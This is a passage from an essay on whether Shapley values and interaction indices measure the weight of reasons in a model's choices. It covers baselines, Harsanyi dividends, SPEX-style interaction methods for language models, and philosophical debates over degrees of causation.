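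Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional average also gives poor attributions when few people share the same values. If nobody else has this applicant's exact income or debt, learning either one identifies her and gives her score of 20. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole −40, so averaged over both orders each gets −20, whatever the coefficients are. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of the ten available features, the conditional average gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten attributions equal. Averaging over people with similar values reduces the problem, but it isn't clear how similar they should be.

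A score can have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, the output is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common cases: both features are 1, only x is 1, or only y is 1. Changing y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But x is less likely to be 1 when y is 1, so y gets a score of about −8 when both are 1. When only x is 1, the absence of y gets a score of about +16.

Defenders of the conditional average want scores to be true to the data, so that they respect how features go together in the world. Others want scores to be true to the model. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) describes an argument for the second position by Dominik Janzing and colleagues, who hold that it is proper to set one feature to a value and leave the others alone because standard learning algorithms don't explicitly model how features depend on one another. Watson thinks each approach answers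 a different question. Replacing values without regard to correlations suits someone who wants to know what the model has learned, while preserving the correlations suits someone who wants to know about the wider system the model belongs to.

Staying true to the model seems better for measuring how much a consideration weighed in a model's choice, because a feature the model doesn't use can't have weighed in that choice. But a score of 0 then shows only that the model doesn't use the feature directly. The lender's model still disadvantages renters, since they tend to earn less. The conditional average doesn't always detect such effects either. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which x₁ is equally likely to be 1, −1, 2 or −2, the model uses only x₁, and a protected characteristic x₂ equals x₁². Both approaches give x₂ a score of 0, although the model's outputs vary more for one group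 than the other.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Staying true to the model also has a drawback, because replacing some features while keeping others can produce impossible cases, such as Watson's "teenage grandmothers". The model's outputs for these cases may be arbitrary, since its training data contained nothing like them.

The pain example from the discussion of overlapping reasons is an extreme case. Suppose two models score the reasons not to shoot Vic. The first gives 10 if the pain would be severe and otherwise 4 if there would be any pain. The second gives 4 for pain and 6 more if it is severe. Both give 0 for no pain, 4 for mild pain and 10 for severe pain, so they agree in every possible case. They disagree only about severe pain without pain, to which the first gives 10 and the second gives 6.

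Shapley values use that impossible case. With no pain as the baseline, the first model's scores are 2 for pain and 8 for severe pain, and the second model's are 4 and 6. So a difference that could never affect a decision changes how much pain appears to matter. The conditional average uses only cases that occur. If no pain, mild pain and severe pain are equally common, it gives about 1.2 to pain and 4.2 to severe pain in both models. Averaging only over the orders in which pain is added before severe pain also avoids the impossible case, and gives 4 and 6 in both.

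One can also merge the overlapping features, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilisation. A single feature for the amount of pain would score 10 against no pain. Merging seems best when the features describe one thing in several ways, as they do here. It is less attractive when they are different considerations that can't be varied independently. In a case about a coerced promise, for example, the text "somebody threatened you into it" makes no sense without the promise, but people still want to know what effect the threat had.

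### Is a missing reason a reason against?

The choice of reference also determines whether the absence of a reason counts for nothing or counts against the act. Suppose a toothache has a coefficient of 10 in a linear formula for going to the dentist, and r is the share of reference cases with a toothache. Having a toothache then contributes 10 × (1 − r), and not having one contributes −10r, which is zero only if no reference case has a toothache.

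| Reference cases | Toothache | No toothache |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a toothache (r = 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Half have one (r = 0.5) | 5 | −5 |
| Everybody has one (r = 1) | 0 | −10 |

Keeling's two codings, which score an absent factor as 0 or −1, correspond to the first two rows. The difference between having a toothache and not having one is 10 in every row. The rows differ in how much of that 10 appears as a reason to go when there is a toothache, and how much appears as a reason not to go when there isn't.

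In ordinary thought, the absence of a consideration sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't. Not having promised to do something is usually no reason against doing it, but an applicant's lack of a driving licence is a reason not to hire them as a driver, presumably because drivers are supposed to have one. A population-average baseline doesn't capture this difference, because it reflects what is common, not what people have a right to expect. If only one in ten applicants had a licence, and having one had a coefficient of 10, lacking one would contribute only −1.

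When considerations are either present or absent, measuring against a reference case with none of them seems closest to what people mean by the weight of a reason. A promise with a weight of 6 then gets the full 6 even if everyone has made one. This works less well for quantities such as income, because an income of 0 is itself a striking fact about a person.

### Fitting the comparison to the person asking

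Watson concludes that no reference is right for everyone, since people who ask for explanations have different beliefs and aims. In his method, the person asking proposes several comparison groups. Each group contains cases that are relevant to that person but had a different outcome, such as successful applicants of the same age. The method computes Shapley values against each group and selects the group whose scores lead the person to the action with the highest expected utility. Watson proves that the resulting scores are the only ones that satisfy both the usual Shapley axioms and a further axiom requiring this choice of group.

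One of his examples uses data on German loan applicants. A hypothetical applicant called Ruth has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, just below the 0.74 the bank requires. The average prediction is 0.70, so ordinary SHAP scores would explain why she did slightly better than average. Ruth wants a loan soon and would rather change its terms than save more. Compared with successful applicants who have similar demographic characteristics, the length of her loan scores −0.115 and the amount scores +0.061, in log-odds. She therefore learns that she should repay sooner and needn't borrow less. Her age has a larger negative score, −0.168, even though the comparison was supposed to hold such characteristics fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a stricter version, in which the reference has the applicant's own value for anything she can't change, so those features score exactly 0.

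That would be good advice for Ruth, but a bad way to find out whether the bank's model penalises her for her age. Another of Watson's examples shows the difference between useful advice and weight especially clearly. Two patients have identical medical records and the same predicted progression of diabetes, but one would rather eat less fat and the other fewer carbohydrates, so the method gives them different comparison groups. Body mass index scores 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2 for the first patient, compared with 42.6 and 66.9 for the second. The patients' food preferences can't affect how much body mass index weighed in the model's prediction.

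Watson considers the objection that people will choose the comparison that confirms what they already want to believe. He replies that sometimes no cases will fit that comparison, that scores based on a few cases will be unstable and so fail proper statistical tests, and that stating the comparison openly makes manipulation harder.

These replies don't cover a choice among several large groups, as in Watson's own example about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers. Suing is worth 5 to him if the program is biased and −1 if it isn't, so if the probability of bias is p, the expected payoff is 6p − 1. Watson treats higher scores for race as evidence of bias, and prefers the comparison group that makes bias look more likely because it gives suing a higher expected payoff. By that standard, a group that exaggerated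 the role of race would be even better. The defendant could avoid this problem by choosing the comparison group before seeing any scores, based on which group would be most informative about whether the program is biased.

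## How the scores treat enablers, defeaters and joint reasons

Shapley values are fixed once someone chooses what to compare a missing consideration with, but models that combine considerations in quite different ways can have the same values. In the promise example, where the assistant computes 6P(1 − D) − 4C, the promise scores 3 and the threat scores −3. Someone who saw only those scores would probably think the threat was a reason against going, but in this formula it only stops the promise from counting. Telling the two apart requires separating what each consideration does alone from what considerations do only together.

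### Interaction terms

The interaction term of two considerations is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For the promise and the threat, it is 0 − 6 − 0 + 0 = −6. For any set S of considerations, the interaction term is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L),

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including S itself and the empty set, and v(L) is the model's output when only the members of L are present. If S has three members, one adds the outputs for the full set and for each member alone, then subtracts the outputs for each pair and for the empty set. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend.

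Only three of the assistant's terms aren't zero: 6 for the promise alone, −4 for the cost alone, and −6 for the promise and the threat jointly. These are the coefficients in the multiplied-out formula. But the definition uses only outputs, so it also applies to a model whose formula nobody can read. Adding up the terms of all the sets whose members are present gives the output. With a promise and a cost but no threat, for example, the terms are 6 and −4, and the score is 2.

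Game theorists have long known how these terms relate to the Shapley value, and Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work out the consequences for explaining models. The Shapley value of consideration i is

φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i. In other words, the Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the members of its set. The promise's 3 is its own 6 plus half of the joint −6.

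Shapley values don't assume that the model adds its considerations up. The scores include joint effects, but you can't tell from them how much of each score comes from those effects. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can even score zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

### The philosophers' cases

Suppose a model's output is 0 with neither of two considerations, a with the first alone, b with the second alone, and t with both. The first consideration's Shapley value is then (a + t − b)/2, and the interaction term is t − a − b. If a and b rise by the same amount while t stays fixed, the interaction term changes but the Shapley values don't, so very different cases can have the same scores.

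| Case | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction term | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, threat (disabler) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 3, −3 |
| Need for help, own fault (attenuator) | 6 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 4.5, −1.5 |
| Need for help, nobody else around (amplifier) | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 9, 3 |
| Benefit, sentience (enabler) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3, 3 |
| Enjoyment, of humiliating people (reversal) | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 | 0, −6 |
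| Heat, rain (going for a run) | −5 | −5 | −3 | 7 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |
| Exactly one of two | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0, 0 |

The first five rows each contain one reason and one fact that, according to holists, only affects that reason, so the reason's embedded weight is the whole output when both are present. This weight equals the reason's own interaction term plus the entire joint term, but the Shapley value adds only half of the joint term. The disabled promise gets 3 instead of 0, the attenuated need gets 4.5 instead of 3, the amplified need gets 9 instead of 12, and the benefit gets 3 instead of 6. Dancy thinks that when someone enjoys humiliating people, their enjoyment counts against helping them, but its score is 0.

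If heat and rain had each been −4 alone instead of −5, their interaction term would have been 5 instead of 7, but each would still have scored −1.5.

The last three rows show the patterns in Keeling's dilemma. "Both needed" and "either is enough" have the same scores, but their interaction terms have opposite signs. In the "exactly one of two" case, if both villains get past the guards, each villain's success scores 0, the same as a fact the model ignores, even though stopping either of them would set off the bomb.

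### Disabled, outweighed or excluded

A second assistant, by contrast, computes 3P − 3D − 4C. Here the threat is a reason of weight 3 against going. It offsets the promise but doesn't change the promise's weight, and a more serious threat would outweigh the promise.

| | 6P(1 − D) − 4C | 3P − 3D − 4C |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a promise only | 6 | 3 |
| Score with a threat only | 0 | −3 |
| Score with all three | −4 | −4 |
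| Shapley values of P, D and C | 3, −3, −4 | 3, −3, −4 |
| Interaction term of P and D | −6 | 0 |

The two assistants give the same advice when all three facts hold. But if the user promised freely and going is costly, the original advises going and the additive one advises staying. Anyone who treats the Shapley values as fixed weights is, in effect, mistaking the original assistant for the additive one. The interaction term between the promise and the threat distinguishes them.

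Interaction terms don't help with exclusionary reasons, though. Suppose two programs advise the parent tempted by the espresso machine, again with weights of 8 for the enjoyment of coffee and 1 for the benefit to the daughter. One program multiplies the enjoyment by zero if the parent promised to consider only the daughter's interests. The other calculates the full balance of reasons, 8 − 1 = 7, but if the parent made that promise, it ignores the balance and decides on the daughter's interests alone. Both programs score the machine at −1 with the promise and 7 without it.

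The two programs give the same output in every case, so an attribution method that uses only outputs has to give them the same scores. With the benefit to the daughter held fixed and the other two considerations absent from the baseline, the enjoyment gets 4, the promise gets −4 and the interaction term is −8. More runs or larger sets of considerations wouldn't distinguish the two programs.

Evidence from inside the model might show whether the enjoyment was disabled or excluded. In the program that works out the full balance, one could find the 7 and check that the program didn't use it. This is much harder in a neural network. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* explains that researchers usually label a feature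 by looking at the texts that activate it most, which shows when the feature is active but not what it does. Many methods for estimating what it does rely on local linear approximations, which may miss nonlinear interactions such as exclusion and disabling.

Even complete access might not be enough. The program that multiplies the enjoyment by zero could calculate the 8 first, so it too would briefly contain the enjoyment's full weight. It would be odd if the order of two steps decided whether a reason had been excluded or disabled. A better test may be whether the model still uses the weight for something else while the promise is in force. For example, a program that suggested saving up for the machine from the parent's next salary would be treating the enjoyment as a reason that still counts. Checking this would require looking at more than one kind of output.

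### Interaction indices

Twenty considerations produce over a million interaction terms, which is too many to read. Interaction indices therefore score only sets of up to k considerations, and they differ in how they handle the terms for larger sets.

Suppose a promise counts for 6 only if the user made it freely and the friend still wants the user to come. The only nonzero term is then a 6 for all three considerations together. With k = 2, three common indices give these scores.

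| Index | Each consideration | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs of considerations by treating a pair as a single player, adding the players in random order, and averaging the pair's interaction given the players already added. Single considerations keep their ordinary Shapley values. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the scores don't sum to the output and that the index can therefore exaggerate interactions or give them what looks like the wrong sign.

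Their own index leaves the terms of sets smaller than k unchanged and divides each larger term equally among its subsets of size k. Here the three pairs share the 6, and no consideration gets credit alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this is the only index that satisfies versions of the usual Shapley axioms and a further axiom, which prevents interactions in larger sets from adding to the scores of sets smaller than k.

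*Faith-Shap* (2022) instead extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It finds the scores for single considerations and pairs that best predict the model's output across all combinations, and the paper proves that only one such index satisfies the usual axioms. In this example, the Faith-Shap scores have a total squared error of 6 over the combinations of one or two considerations, against 12 for the Shapley–Taylor scores. But Faith-Shap gives the promise −1, although a promise never counts against going in this model. Faith-Shap seems better for predicting what the model will do in other cases, and Shapley–Taylor for finding out what a consideration does alone.

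The choice matters less if k is large enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction in the model involves more than k features, the Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and their own extension of Shapley values all recover the model's interaction terms exactly. For the original promise example, k = 2 is enough, and all three give 6 to the promise, −4 to the cost, −6 to the promise and threat together, and 0 to everything else.

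With k = 1, this result means that ordinary Shapley values are exact for generalised additive models, which compute a separate quantity from each feature and add these up. Each quantity can be a curved function of its feature, so a lender could award points for income that level off above some amount. The Shapley value of income is then exactly the applicant's points for income minus the average points for income. As with linear models, this also holds for the conditional average if the features are independent.

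Bordt and von Luxburg also measured interaction in practice, using the average number of features in a model's terms, weighted by the size of each term's contribution. The average is 1 for an additive model. For the promise example with all three facts present, it is (1 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 6) / (6 + 4 + 6), or about 1.4. They compared four kinds of model on four datasets, including German credit records. Additive models did fairly well on all of them, though a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex ones. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had some of the strongest interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. So a model's interactions needn't correspond to anything in the world it is predicting.

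### Finding interactions in language models

Just finding the large terms is difficult for long texts, because even a text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX runs the model on many versions of the text with different words masked, and chooses the masks using an error-correcting code of the kind that recovers messages from noisy transmissions. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies which sets of words interact. The method still needs about 16,000 runs for the shortest texts in their main experiments and 43,000 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words.

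Kang and colleagues tested how well the results predict a model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each text. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average output. They used a small classifier for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two sets of questions: DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting, and HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several Wikipedia articles. The table also gives scores for SHAP and the better of two other additive methods.

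| Task and length | SPEX | Best other additive method | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's results aren't surprising, because Shapley values have to sum to the output for the complete text, while about half of each test text was masked. The other additive methods better indicate how additive the models are. They do reasonably well on reviews, where each word may add a little praise or criticism, and considerably worse on questions that require combining information. However, heavily masked texts are unlike what these models usually process, so different interactions may matter when the text is intact.

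For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together. Dhamdhere and colleagues had suggested checking for a similar interaction between "not" and the word it negates, which a model that understands negation should have.

In another example, a trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to say whether it's true that you should not pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination led the model to answer the famous version of the puzzle. The interaction seems more informative than SHAP's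 result that "trolley" counted against the right answer.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX gave negative individual effects to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which mentions that you haven't stretched and might strain yourself. That sentence ought to make the right answer easier, but deleting it raised the model's accuracy from only 11.8% to 20.8%, which is a partial check on the SPEX results.

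SPEX was also more reliable than other interaction methods at finding the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. In one text of 128 sentences, its largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list the necessary sentences, whereas SPEX's results describe how sentences combine. Matching the list therefore shows that SPEX found the relevant sentences, but not that it was right about how the model combined them.

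Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs about tenfold. They found that when a set of words has a large effect, removing one word usually leaves a set that also has a large effect. In 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for an average of over 80% of the smaller sets. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains a tree ensemble to predict the language model's output when words are masked, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms predicted the model's output as well as the full set did.

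The finding about smaller sets doesn't mean that the members of an interaction usually matter alone, because SPEX and ProxySPEX use a different kind of term, which depends on whether an odd or even number of a set's members are masked. "Both needed", "either is enough" and a reason with a disabler all have individual terms as large as their joint term, even though in "both needed" neither consideration does anything alone. "Exactly one of two" has a joint term but no individual ones. The finding therefore suggests that language models seldom depend strongly on "exactly one of two" patterns, but it doesn't distinguish between the others. Converting the terms into the interaction terms defined earlier does distinguish them.

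Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) improved the estimates in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They point out that ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the trees rather than those of the model the trees imitate. Their method, ProxySHAP, extracts interactions from the trees faster and can correct for the difference between the trees and the model. On 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. The correction works well for single features, but for larger sets it can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features.

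Several studies, including *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), agree that most interaction terms in language models are close to zero. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of terms were enough to closely reproduce a model's output for every way of masking a question.

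But their main result is that large interaction terms often changed a lot after trivial changes to the wording around multiple-choice questions, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when a model gave the same answer, 60% to 80% of these terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one example, where the model's answer did change, the term for "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across 50 open models, terms for larger sets of words were generally less stable.

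Qin and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is less stable than their answers suggest. This may be right, but part of the instability could come from the measure. The interaction term of four words adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output varies a little and independently, the term typically varies four times as much as a single output. Kang and colleagues avoid working directly with such terms because they can amplify small amounts of noise in the outputs. A single large interaction among many words therefore doesn't establish how a model weighs things.

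It's also possible to overestimate how much interactions matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for arithmetic. An additive method with 300 runs did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, and searched ten times as many heads. But ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 runs in similar experiments, so this didn't test ProxySPEX at its best.

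Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents, such as tool use, memory and instructions to reflect, which made estimation unnecessary. On HotpotQA questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an additive formula explained 92% of the variation in performance. It also predicted left-out combinations better than a formula that included terms for pairs of components. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive and that developers can assess each one independently.

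The data don't fully support that advice. Much of the good fit comes from tool use, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 on the performance measure and those without it averaged 0.043. Reflection has a slightly positive Shapley value, 0.004, but adding it to an agent that only used tools lowered performance from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repetitions. An additive description can therefore be accurate overall and still mislead someone deciding whether to add a component to a particular agent.

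### Which consideration is the condition?

Interaction scores can show that two considerations work together, but they don't directly show which is the reason and which is the condition. Treating the consideration that has no effect alone as the condition gives the right result for disablers, amplifiers and attenuators. For example, the promise has an individual term of 6 and the threat has a term of 0, so the threat is the condition. The rule fails for enablers, because a benefit and a creature's sentience both have individual terms of 0.

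The rule also depends on the baseline. Suppose half of users have made a promise and, independently, half have received a threat. If missing facts take values from this population, the promise's term becomes 1.5, while the threat's term and their interaction term both become −1.5. The threat now seems to count against going even without the promise, because half the population has made a promise that a threat would cancel.

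Baniecki and colleagues propose directional scores, called meta-attributions, that measure how much the presence of one feature changes another feature's attribution score. In the promise example, adding the threat lowers the promise's Shapley value from 6 to 3, and adding the promise lowers the threat's from 0 to −3, a change of −3 in both cases. They point out that the two changes are always equal for Shapley values, so these scores can't identify the condition either.

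With integrated gradients, one consideration's effect on another's score can differ from the reverse effect, but the difference may have nothing to do with the considerations' roles. If a developer replaces P with P² in the assistant's formula, the threat changes the promise's score by −4 and the promise changes the threat's by −2. If the developer squares D instead, the threat changes the promise's score by −2 and the promise changes the threat's by −4. All three formulas give the same advice in every real case.

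Methods that use a network's internal computations could in principle do better, because they can give different scores to two models with the same outputs. Baniecki and colleagues give an example from a small network trained to add integers. With one such method, a minus sign raised the score of the number after it by 5.38, while the number lowered the minus sign's score by 1.95. The larger effect came from the minus sign, as one would expect if it modifies the number. But this is one example, and nobody has shown that the larger effect generally comes from the modifier.

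Sometimes the model may not distinguish the reason from the enabler at all. In the enabler model, for example, benefit and sentience are interchangeable. People call the benefit the reason because it speaks in favour of helping, whereas sentience explains why benefits to this creature matter. That is a claim about morality, and its plausibility doesn't depend on the model. Someone who rejects the distinction could say that there is a single reason, that helping would benefit a sentient creature. The interaction term of 6 would then be the weight of that reason and wouldn't need to be divided between benefit and sentience.

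## Whether credit can be divided when causes interact

In the promise example, Shapley values split the −6 interaction term between the promise and the threat equally because the symmetry axiom requires it. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1980s about whether there is a right way to split an interaction. They usually discuss causes such as genes and environment, not reasons, but a model's inputs cause its output, so their arguments apply to attribution scores too.

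### Gravity and genes

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Examining that particle and the forces on it is enough to answer this. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone would accelerate it in the same direction at 2. Together they produce 5, so gravity's share is three fifths.

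Genes and environment are different. A corn seed doesn't grow without soil, water or light, and soil without a seed doesn't produce a plant. If a plant grows to 6 feet, all 6 feet are a joint effect, and Sober holds that there is no fact about how many of them came from the genes. The Shapley value would still credit 3 feet to each. But it would credit half the height to the genes for every plant, whatever its genes and soil were like, so the equal split seems to come from the method rather than from anything about the plant.

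Sober also separates the contribution a cause makes from the difference it makes. If all the plants in a field have the same genes, differences in soil explain all the variation in their height, although every plant still needs its genes. Contribution and difference can differ even when causes add. If every particle in a laboratory feels the same gravity, electricity makes all the difference between them, while gravity still contributes 3 to each. Similarly, for the assistant whose users had all made a promise, the promise scored 6 against an empty baseline and 0 against the average user. When causes add, both are well defined. When they interact, a study of how a population varies can show what difference genes make, but not what share of one plant's height they produced.

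Asking which of two causes was stronger is less demanding than dividing credit between them. Maxwell and Sober (2025), in *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, consider Sue, who has lung cancer at 50 after thirty years of smoking and inhaling asbestos. Their "zeroing-out" test, like ablation, starts from what actually happened and removes each cause in turn. A rival test, "adding-in", starts from her state at 20, before either exposure, and adds one cause at a time. Suppose her risk was 20% with both exposures, 12% with smoking alone, 4% with asbestos alone and 1% with neither.

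| Test | Smoking | Asbestos | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing-out | 16 points | 8 points | 24 points |
| Adding-in | 11 points | 3 points | 14 points |

Smoking is stronger on both tests, but the two exposures together raised Sue's risk by 19 points, and neither row divides that increase between them. Maxwell and Sober show that the tests agree in cases like hers, where the probabilities are related in a way they call monotonic, and can disagree elsewhere. If strength means the size of an effect, the promise and the threat are an extreme example of disagreement, because adding-in gives the promise a strength of 6 and the threat 0, and zeroing-out reverses the two values.

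### Can something be more of a cause?

Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, thinks interaction is no particular obstacle to saying how strong a cause was. He defines a cause's strength as the level of the effect with the cause minus its level with some alternative, against the same background. Striking a match has a large effect if there is oxygen and none if there isn't. The effect of bringing on a substitute in sport depends on who goes off. Northcott compares causal strength to relative velocity, which depends on a frame of reference but is objective once someone has chosen the frame.

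By this measure, the promise has a strength of 6 when there is no threat and 0 when there is one, and both statements are true. Likewise, the corn plant's genes are responsible for all 6 feet of its height, and so is its environment. Northcott accepts results like this, since he holds that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect. But he has given up dividing the effect, because shares can't add up to more than the whole. Northcott and Sober therefore disagree less than they seem to, since one can say exactly what each cause did against a given background even though it may have no share of the effect.

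Other defenders of degrees of causation measure how close a cause came to being necessary for the effect, or how close it came to being sufficient. Ablation roughly measures the first, and adding a consideration alone roughly measures the second. The two measures often conflict. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Carolina Sartorio imagines cooking a bean dish with black beans and cilantro, where any beans would have worked but no other herb would. The beans contributed more in that they came closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro contributed more in that it was necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more overall, and concludes that causation doesn't come in degrees.

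Demirtas (2022) replies in *Causation comes in degrees* that this conclusion is premature. Utilitarianism and Kant's Categorical Imperative sometimes differ on which actions are right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. He also thinks that giving up degrees of causation would be a serious loss, since people often use them. For example, if bad roads are more of a cause of accidents than bad driving, a government should probably spend its money on the roads.

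The first reply is right that a conflict between two criteria doesn't prove there is nothing for them to measure. But utilitarians and Kantians each think the other side is wrong, and it's hard to believe that someone who mentions the cilantro is making a mistake about the beans. The second reply seems weaker. To decide between roads and driving lessons, a government needs to know how many accidents each would prevent, and it can know that without dividing past accidents between them.

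In Demirtas's clearest examples, the contributions also add up. Suzy picks 600 of 1,000 apples and Billy picks 400, or Suzy pours seven of the ten gallons in a tank and Timmy pours three. Sober could agree with him about both. Demirtas also gives a harder example, in which ten teenagers of different strengths push a boulder off a trapped climber. The strongest transfers the most energy, but all ten are equally necessary. Demirtas allows that some criteria may rank her first and others may not.

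### Do we need degrees at all?

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further than Sartorio and argue that degrees of causation are unnecessary as well as unworkable. Their argument is about causation between particular events. They find it plausible that, across a whole population, smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Similarly, a reason's general weight in a model's choices may come in degrees even if its weight in a particular choice doesn't.

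They call their first argument "cutting out the middleman". Suppose one person's waste adds ten litres of poison to a lake and another's adds a drop. The first is more to blame, and one could explain this by saying that he was more of a cause of the pollution, or simply that he caused more pollution. Whatever makes something "more of a cause", such as being more necessary or raising a probability more, can explain the difference in blame by itself. This seems right about the assistant. Someone who knows that the promise adds 6 when there is no threat and nothing when there is one learns nothing more about the model from being told that the promise contributed 3.

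Baron and colleagues recognise that one could try to eliminate almost any concept this way, including causation itself. So they also argue that no single measure deserves to be called the degree of causation. Suppose one co-author had the idea for a paper, a second spent the most hours on it and a third wrote most of the words. The others may owe the most gratitude to the first and still think she should do the revisions because she has done so little work. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, and calling one of them the real contribution would wrongly suggest that it matters most.

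There is evidence against this claim. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) finds that nearly all popular measures of causation combine sufficiency and necessity, and that they are often mathematically similar or identical. In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2017) derives various measures from sets of plausible conditions and argues for one of them, the difference that intervening on the cause makes to the probability of the effect. If he is right, one measure is privileged. But his measure is much like Northcott's, and the value it gives the promise still depends on whether there is a threat in the background.

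Baron and colleagues' last argument concerns combining the measures into an overall ranking. It relies on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences. They list four conditions that the overall ranking should meet:

- It should work for any pattern of underlying rankings.
- If one cause is ahead on every measure, it should be ahead overall.
- The order of two causes should not depend on how they compare with a third.
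- No single measure should always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all four conditions when there are at least three things to rank. The theorem assumes that we know only the order of the options on each measure, or at least can't compare amounts between measures. That fits the co-authors, because there is no way to convert ideas into hours. It doesn't fit attribution scores, where the effect of adding a consideration first and the effect of adding it last are both amounts of the same output. Shapley values average these amounts, and the averages meet all four conditions, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out an overall score here. But averages with other weights can also meet the conditions, so the conditions don't determine which score to use.

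### What people's judgements show

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg reply in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026) that degrees of causation don't have to be unique to exist and be useful. Nutritionists score diets in several incompatible ways, yet they agree that a poor diet causes disease, and the scores help people decide what to eat. Illari and colleagues think degrees are especially useful when there are too many causes to list. For example, one map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them.

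They also object to the suggestion that graded answers only reflect how confident people are that something was a cause. In one experiment on businesses that dump waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. The answers also follow consistent patterns. If you win a prize only by both rolling a six and tossing heads, people say the six was more of a cause. If either would have been enough and you get both, they say the heads, the more probable event, was more of a cause.

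Attribution scores reproduce only half of this pattern. Suppose the output is 1 for a win, and events left out keep their usual probabilities. When a win requires both the six and the heads, their Shapley values are about 0.63 and 0.29. When either is enough, each gets about 0.21, because learning of either one makes the win certain. Adding each event alone or ablating it also gives equal scores in that case. People's judgements are graded and systematic, but they don't seem to be estimates of any of these quantities.

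The experiments therefore give good reason to think that people see causation as a matter of degree. They don't show that a particular effect has a correct division among its causes, and Illari and colleagues don't claim that it does. They take no metaphysical position, and they agree with the critics that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Their argument supports using attribution scores as summaries, like diet scores. But a diet score isn't the amount of anything in the diet, and an attribution score of this kind may not be the weight of any reason in the choice.

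### A set of answers

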